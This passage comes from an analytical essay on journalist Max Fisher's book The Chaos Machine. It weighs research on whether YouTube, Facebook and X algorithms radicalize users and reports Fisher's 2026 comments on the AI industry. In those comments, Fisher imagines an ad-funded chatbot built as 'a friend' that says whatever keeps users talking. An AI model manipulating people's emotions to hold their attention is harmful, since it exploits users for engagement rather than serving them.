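"How YouTube Radicalized Brazil" followed in August, and its headline made a much larger claim. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) summarised the finding that, after a video about politics or even entertainment, YouTube's recommendations "often favored right-wing, conspiracy-filled channels". According to Tubefilter, one far-right video led to more and more of them. Tubefilter credits the server test to the Federal University of Minas Gerais, but the Berkman Klein Center credits its own team. Taub and Fisher also interviewed Brazilians who said that YouTube had changed their politics. Maurício Martins, a local official in President Jair Bolsonaro's party, said that he had started with a recommended video and that the ones after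 it were "my political education".

YouTube disputed the method and said its system favoured no viewpoint. Its spokesman, Farshad Shadloo, said that "authoritative content is thriving in Brazil", but that doesn't answer the criticism, because good and bad videos can both thrive. The story also had a weakness, which is that the Brazilian right was growing quickly in those years, and an algorithm that promotes whatever is becoming popular would have recommended more right-wing videos anyway. Martins's account is believable, but he cannot know what he would have watched, or how he would have voted, if YouTube had recommended different videos.

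### Who watches extreme videos

A YouTube recommendation can radicalize someone only if they see the video, choose to watch it and come away with different views. Even then, very few people with extreme views ever hurt anyone. People arguing about YouTube often treat evidence that users were shown a video as proof that it radicalized them.

The best early evidence on what people watched came from the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. For the Computational Social Science Lab's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, researchers labelled nearly a thousand channels, from far left to far right with a separate "anti-woke" category, and traced visits to almost ten million videos. If recommendations were drawing people in, viewers should have drifted to the far right during long sessions and reached far-right videos mainly from other videos.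 The researchers found no such pattern. The far-right audience was small and stable, and its members tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they already had these tastes when they came to YouTube.

These records come from desktop computers, not phones, and they show what people clicked but not what else YouTube had offered. A small share of YouTube's audience is also a great many people. Even so, the study looked at real viewers during the years when Fisher was reporting, and its findings are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that YouTube was turning ordinary viewers into extremists. It covers only Americans, though, and Brazil could have been different.

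A 2024 study by Amir Ghasemian and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, then had some accounts continue watching what the person had watched and others follow YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, especially when the history was heavily partisan. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the algorithm pushed people to extremes. The researchers also switched some accounts from far-right to moderate videos, and the recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, as Reason's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) reports. The homepage recommendations took longer to change.

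Reason's headline is fair for the software the researchers tested. But YouTube had announced changes in 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline videos, so these results cannot rule out problems with the earlier algorithm that the Brazilian team had mapped. The results may even show that the changes worked.

Liu, Baum and colleagues separately tested whether slanted recommendations change opinions, in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*. They built a site resembling YouTube, with real videos and recommendations, and offered nearly 9,000 people either a balanced or a slanted selection. The slant affected what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. However, the experiment tested only one sitting, and Martins said his education had taken many videos.

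### Experiments on people's own feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran an experiment with 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). They replaced the algorithm with a plain feed that put the newest posts first for some users, and used the others for comparison. People with the plain feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. After three months, the researchers detected no change in polarization, hostility to the other party or political knowledge.

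*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third did not measurably change any of eight political attitudes either.

These large, careful experiments are evidence against the idea that a feed algorithm can transform a person's politics in a few months. But they took place in 2020, when Facebook had emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these measures had left the ordinary feed with unusually little misinformation. If so, people on the normal algorithm were a poor guide to its usual effects. Changing one person's feed also doesn't undo the algorithm's existing effects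 on friends, politicians and newspapers, who all learn what kind of post spreads.

A later study of X (formerly Twitter), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared the posts the algorithm chose for about 800 users in early 2023 with those a plain feed would have shown them. The algorithm picked more angry posts and more that attacked political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. This is close to what Fisher has long said about engagement, but the finding is about which posts users were shown.

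Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied partisan hostility in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help. A language model picked out posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount. The effect was small, but the experiment lasted only ten days. The researchers changed the supply of one kind of post and left the rest of X's algorithm running, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole algorithm does.

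Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested that on nearly 5,000 American users over seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved from the plain feed to the algorithm used X more and became somewhat more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who moved from the algorithm to the plain feed did not change back, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. If so, the Meta experiments may have missed an effect because they only switched an algorithm off for people who had already used it for years.

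Even on X, the researchers found no significant change in hostility between the parties, and the shift they found in opinion on Ukraine falls far short of radicalization. No experiment has linked a change of feed to violence, and one with a few thousand volunteers would be far too small to detect such a link. The evidence for it still comes from studies of the kind done in Germany, which compare places and weeks and cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the people using it.

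## The Chaos Machine and Fisher's views on technology since

Fisher made his full case against the platforms in *The Chaos Machine*, which came out in September 2022, the year before academics published the Meta election experiments. His earlier news stories about the platforms mostly covered what Facebook or YouTube did in a particular country, but in the book he asks how people everywhere, and then their politics, change when so much news and conversation runs through software designed to hold attention.

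### From bad actors to design

Fisher writes in the opening pages that he first assumed the danger came mostly from propagandists, foreign agents and others who misused the platforms. He thought the platforms themselves were at worst a "passive conduit" for troubles a society already had. By late 2018, when he visited Facebook's headquarters carrying the leaked rulebooks, he suspected that the product itself was a danger. Ira Flatow, the host of Science Friday's *Inside The ‘Chaos Machine’ Of Social Media* (2023), took this to be the book's central argument.

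The difference affects what a company ought to do. Facebook can ban a propagandist or hire moderators who read Sinhala. But if its design is at fault, Facebook could ban every propagandist and still have the problem, and fixing the design might cost it money.

The executives Fisher met were focused on stopping bad actors. He compares the visit to touring a cigarette factory whose managers can't understand why people complain about the health effects of little cardboard boxes. At one point he stopped interviewing and tried to warn two employees who handled crises. He told them that a rumour was appearing on Facebook in country after country that strangers were kidnapping children for sex and for their organs. In a rural part of Indonesia, mobs had formed separately in nine villages and attacked passers-by. By Fisher's account, neither employee asked a question, and one said vaguely that she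 hoped an independent researcher would look into such things one day. He regards QAnon, the American conspiracy theory, as a version of the same rumour, and writes that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted QAnon groups to huge numbers of users.

Fisher later learned that some of Facebook's own researchers had warned in an internal 2018 presentation that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Executives shelved the work and rejected most of its recommendations. This is better evidence than anything Fisher heard at headquarters, because the researchers could study the system from inside and had little reason to embarrass their employer. But The Wall Street Journal, not Fisher, obtained the presentation, and the quoted line from a slide only summarizes whatever data the researchers had.

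The book combines Fisher's reporting with other people's research. An early review in *Kirkus Reviews* describes it as a synthesis of dozens of interviews that concentrates on Facebook. When the book came out, Fisher told Hickey in *Max Fisher on The Chaos Machine* that he was proudest of bringing together the relevant research from neuroscience, social psychology and social science, which he thought nobody had done on that scale. The book applies the method of The Interpreter at greater length, with the same risk that readers learn about the studies only through Fisher's account of them.

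### How attention becomes outrage

Fisher's argument begins with how Silicon Valley's start-ups were funded. He told Science Friday that their investors wanted a quick sale at a very high return rather than slowly growing profits, and that the way to get it was to collect as many users as possible. Within a few years, he said, the companies were openly discussing in internal memos that they had nearly used up the limited supply of people and of minutes in each person's day. After that, a company could grow by expanding into new countries or by getting its existing users to spend more time on its platform.

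Fisher first went to Myanmar in 2014, when the technology companies were arriving. Data was expensive, so Facebook made deals with mobile carriers to preinstall its app on phones and let people use it for free. Many people came to think that Facebook was the internet, and its algorithm chose much of what they saw there.

Recommendation algorithms are designed to get existing users to spend more time on a platform. In *Are You Outraged Yet?*, a review for Literary Review, Carl Miller notes that Fisher ranks these algorithms above every other device for holding attention, including the endless scroll. Fisher doesn't think anyone at Facebook chose to make people angry. He told Science Friday that Silicon Valley has no "big dial" for outrage. Engineers set the system to increase the time people spend, and it finds what works through trial and error.

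According to Fisher, moral outrage and loyalty to a group that has an enemy both work on social media. Hickey suggested a harmless recent example, in which fans took sides over a supposed quarrel between the actors Harry Styles and Chris Pine. Fisher thought it was a great one, and said social media had turned taking a side into an identity, with people to hate, though it hadn't invented the quarrel.

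Fisher's last and most ambitious claim is that users change in response, in what they post and eventually in what they feel and think is right. In the study he cites most, researchers had people send a post expressing outrage on a mock version of Twitter, whether or not they wanted to, and then showed them the post with plenty of likes and shares. Participants became keener to send more such posts, even if they had not been prone to outrage before. Fisher says they also became angrier away from the screen, which he described to Hickey as a change in their "internal nature".

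Because the researchers supplied the likes themselves, their experiment can show that approval trains people to post angrily, but not that a real algorithm provides that approval. For evidence of that, Fisher relies on other experiments, which he says found that platforms greatly extend the reach of posts containing words of outrage. He also told Hickey that outrage spreads because the platforms push it, not because people respond to it. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of the algorithm, which promotes outrage because people respond to it. A few rounds of posting are also weak evidence of a change in someone's nature. Convincing evidence would require testing the same people weeks later, in ordinary life.

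His other main example is an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for four weeks. Their happiness rose by about a third as much as it does with therapy, and their views on political issues became less polarized. The drop in polarization equaled half of the rise in the United States over the past 25 years. Fisher told Hickey that this doesn't make social media responsible for half of the rise. But he then speculated about a society in which everyone is "50 percent more polarized" than they would be without Facebook, which is a different and much larger claim. If polarization had risen from 100 to 120 on some scale, half the rise would be 10 points, so leaving Facebook would take a person from 120 to 110. That person would have been about 9% more polarized with Facebook than without it (120 ÷ 110).

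Fisher also takes the gain in happiness as evidence that people use Facebook because they are physically addicted to it. They may be, but people also keep habits that make them a little unhappy because their friends are there, or because they have never tried stopping. Like the internet outages in Germany, the experiment removed everything on Facebook at once, so it cannot isolate the algorithm's effect.

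### Switching the algorithms off

In the book, Fisher proposes turning off the recommendation algorithms. According to Miller's summary, he expects that the internet would be less engaging, but fewer families would be burned in their homes, fewer children would miss vaccines and perhaps fewer democracies would break down.

This would deal with the cause he identifies, and Facebook could do it without deciding which opinions to allow. But it might do less good than he hopes. In the 2020 election experiment, people with a plain feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The kidnapping rumour in Indonesia also spread on WhatsApp, which has no feed to switch off.

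Fisher sounded less sure six months after publication, when he told Science Friday that people need social media too much for anyone simply to turn it off or shut the companies down. He described two schools of thought. Some people think the platforms, like cigarettes, are inherently harmful, so the state can only make them harder to get. Others hope that precise regulation could change the companies' incentives and make social media less destructive. Fisher thought it "too early to say" which was right. The host, Ira Flatow, doubted that the companies would accept anything that made them less money, and Fisher said that, unfortunately, he agreed.

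His advice to individuals is more definite. He told Hickey to think of social media as a drug, like coffee or wine, which people can enjoy if they know what it does to them. Someone who gets annoyed with a friend after two drinks can learn to blame the drink, and he thinks people can learn to do the same with Twitter. He recommends fixed times for going online, a grey phone screen, and a private browser window for YouTube, so that it can't base recommendations on past viewing. Above all, he advises against quoting other people's posts to mock them, because the mockery trains the person who does it. His objection isn't about manners, and he says there are good reasons why Americans can't all get along.

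### What reviewers made of the book

Most reviews of *The Chaos Machine* were favourable. Little, Brown's page for the book lists it as a finalist for the Helen Bernstein Book Award for journalism and quotes praise from The New York Times Book Review and Ezra Klein. Neither was disinterested, since Fisher was a reporter at the newspaper and had worked at Vox, which Klein co-founded.

In a University of Guam review also titled *The Chaos Machine*, Schreiner found Fisher convincing on the point that research is still catching up with the damage done by social media. Mary McGill wrote in the Irish Independent that the book's claim might sound overheated "in less assured hands", according to Book Marks' *Mary McGill*. She most admired how Fisher traces events as different as the Gamergate harassment campaign and the unrest in Myanmar to a design that puts engagement first.

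Miller thought that the writing "really crackles" where Fisher reports in person. At a hospital in Maceió, Brazil, doctors were dealing both with the Zika virus and with parents whom YouTube videos had turned against vaccines. On a mountain road in Sri Lanka, Fisher visited a family in a concrete house with no running water but plenty of smartphones, who could recite memes about Muslim plots word for word. Miller found the argument more familiar from earlier books by Tim Wu, Evgeny Morozov and Andrew Keen, but wrote that none of them had so clearly connected the harvesting of attention to recommendation algorithms, and those to radicalization. That clarity makes the book persuasive, but the research is weakest on the link between the algorithms and radicalization. Miller's own reservation was that the remedy seemed unlikely to happen.

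A reviewer of *The Chaos Machine* excerpted on Book Marks raised a more basic doubt, pointing out that the Khmer Rouge carried out a genocide without Facebook and that there were lynch mobs long before Twitter. The reviewer thought that working out what the algorithms add would take years and require more than a reporter's or a programmer's tools.

Miller's review contains a possible reply, that hatred of the Rohingya goes back to the early 20th century but turned into genocide only in 2012, when the government lifted its restrictions on the media. These dates support Fisher less than they seem to. He told Hickey that people in Myanmar couldn't get a mobile phone until about 2016, and even if that is a couple of years late, Facebook can explain very little of what happened there in 2012. It could have contributed far more in 2017, which is when Fisher says the genocide took place. Fisher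 also claims less than Miller does. He told Science Friday that Facebook "helped contribute" to the genocide and was not the only cause, and he suggested to Hickey that American polarization has perhaps thirty causes, which multiply one another. If so, Facebook may matter a good deal without being the most important of them.

### Lawsuits, chatbots and the AI industry

Two days before the book came out, Fisher talked about it on Jon Favreau's podcast *Offline*, in the episode *The Inside Story of How Silicon Valley Rewired Our Brains* (Crooked Media, 2022). He joined the show the following spring, and he and Favreau often returned to AI. In July 2023 they discussed how reporters might use it. Fisher's last episode as a regular, *AI News Anchors, Dems $20 Million Plan to Study Men* (Crooked Media, May 2025), included segments on a new AI model and fake news. He came back as a guest that November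 to discuss what would happen if the AI bubble burst, in *Max Returns! AI Bubbles, Info Silos, and 67* (Crooked Media, 2025).

Fisher gave his opinions at length in another appearance, on the Offline with Jon Favreau episode *Zuckerberg Takes the Stand, Pete Hegseth vs. AI, and Max-Maxxing* (2026), recorded that February. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had just testified in Los Angeles in a suit against Meta and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had hooked her as a child and led to depression and suicidal thoughts. At least 1,500 similar suits were pending.

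Fisher thought the case was strong because the chain of cause and effect was short. To win damages, he said, a plaintiff has to show that the company's decisions harmed a particular person, not just that medical misinformation spreads on Facebook or that heavy users are more often depressed. He compared the suit to the tobacco cases of the 1990s. Cigarette makers had always argued that smokers chose to smoke, and lawyers defeated that defence by showing that the companies had deliberately made cigarettes addictive.

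The comparison is a good one for the defence of free choice, but it is weaker on the evidence of harm. As Fisher said, the link between smoking and cancer had been settled for forty years by then, so the lawyers had only addiction left to prove. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media does. Much of the book is also about riots and elections, which a verdict about one teenager would not address.

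Favreau asked Fisher to place his view of AI on a scale from "annoying slop" to "apocalypse soon". Fisher said he still had "absolute zero faith in the AI industry". He also said that the singularity, the point at which AI would improve itself beyond human control, "is not coming", but gave no reasons. He had still become a little more hopeful, because he kept reading about good uses, such as finding tumours early in medical scans and doing research for law firms. He argued that if these uses make enough money, companies will have less reason to push chatbots that replace friends and lovers. Favreau asked why they wouldn't do both, and Fisher agreed that they might. That seems likelier, since a company that sells software to hospitals can also sell companion chatbots.

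OpenAI had just announced that it would show ads to people who use ChatGPT for free. Fisher worried less about advertisers influencing the answers than about OpenAI developing the same incentives as Facebook. He said that a company that depends on advertising needs to keep people using its product, and that a chatbot is unusually good at appealing to their emotions. He imagined a company building "a friend" that says whatever will keep someone talking, so that they see more ads.

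Fisher thought Anthropic, which had mocked the plan in its Super Bowl commercials, wanted to be "the Whole Foods of AI", a reference to the expensive organic grocer. He warned against thinking of it as the good company and said all AI companies have an interest in exaggerating their differences. But even if Anthropic's responsible image was only marketing, he took it as a good sign that the company saw a market for that image.

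He didn't expect such scruples to last through hard times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to bar Anthropic from military supply chains because it wanted to stop the government from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision. Fisher was sure the Pentagon would find another company to do the work. He also expected the AI bubble to eventually deflate, if not burst, after which AI companies would compete for any contract they could get. The only answer he saw was "a more responsible DOD" (Department of Defense). He supported national and international rules for AI, though he joked that a branch of government that existed to pass laws was a fantasy.

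Fisher was calmer about AI-generated video. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, had released a model that made realistic clips of film stars, and Hollywood studios were demanding that it stop using their material. Fisher said he felt nothing when he watched the clips. He argued that people go to a Brad Pitt film because they have known Brad Pitt for years, and that AI can only rework what already exists. He thought TikTok creators had the most to fear, because AI can replace their short videos cheaply. Designers had similarly told him that those who drew simple icons for company websites were losing work, while those who designed the whole look of a show used AI to try out more ideas. Favreau was less reassured. He pointed out that prestige television is a small part of what people watch and that writers might soon make whole films with a fraction of the usual crew.

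Fisher mostly fears that AI companies will make their money by keeping people on a screen, which is what he already disliked about Facebook. He did not develop a position in this conversation on catastrophic risk from AI, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

### Making videos for YouTube

In the same episode, Fisher explained why he had started *The Bigger Picture* on YouTube, whose harms he had reported. He told Favreau that he still had "some real trepidations" and still believed what he had said about the platform. He would prefer the media of twenty years ago, when people got their news from newspapers, but he was tired of lamenting that audiences had left and of trying to persuade them to come back. At Vox he might spend a week on an article that 50,000 people read, then a day with Johnny Harris on a video about it that got three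 million views. He now wanted to establish "a beachhead for the values of traditional news" on the social web.

The first video was a long investigation of ICE, the American immigration police. Fisher drew on court filings, budget documents and other people's reporting to argue that the agency's operations were part of a plan for authoritarian rule. He said YouTube's viewers are mostly young and contrarian and may instinctively lean right, so he had to consider how to present a story whose message was "fundamentally progressive". He thought good pictures could keep them watching for forty minutes.

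Much of the footage came from bystanders filming ICE officers on their phones. Fisher admitted, almost grudgingly, that this was an effective use of social media, and the one its founders had promised at the time of the Arab Spring. Activists and then journalists picked up the videos, and some became evidence in federal court. The videos presumably spread because they make people angry, which is the reason he gives in the book. He has never objected to anger as such, as his advice to Hickey shows, but an algorithm that promotes whatever angers people cannot distinguish a video of real abuse from a false rumour about sterilisation pills.

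Fisher said he hoped to use what is good about YouTube "instead of just falling victim to what's bad about it". He didn't say how he would know if he was failing. If the results of the mock Twitter experiment apply more widely, approval changes what people post without their noticing, and a presenter who can see how many people watched each video gets a lot of approval.
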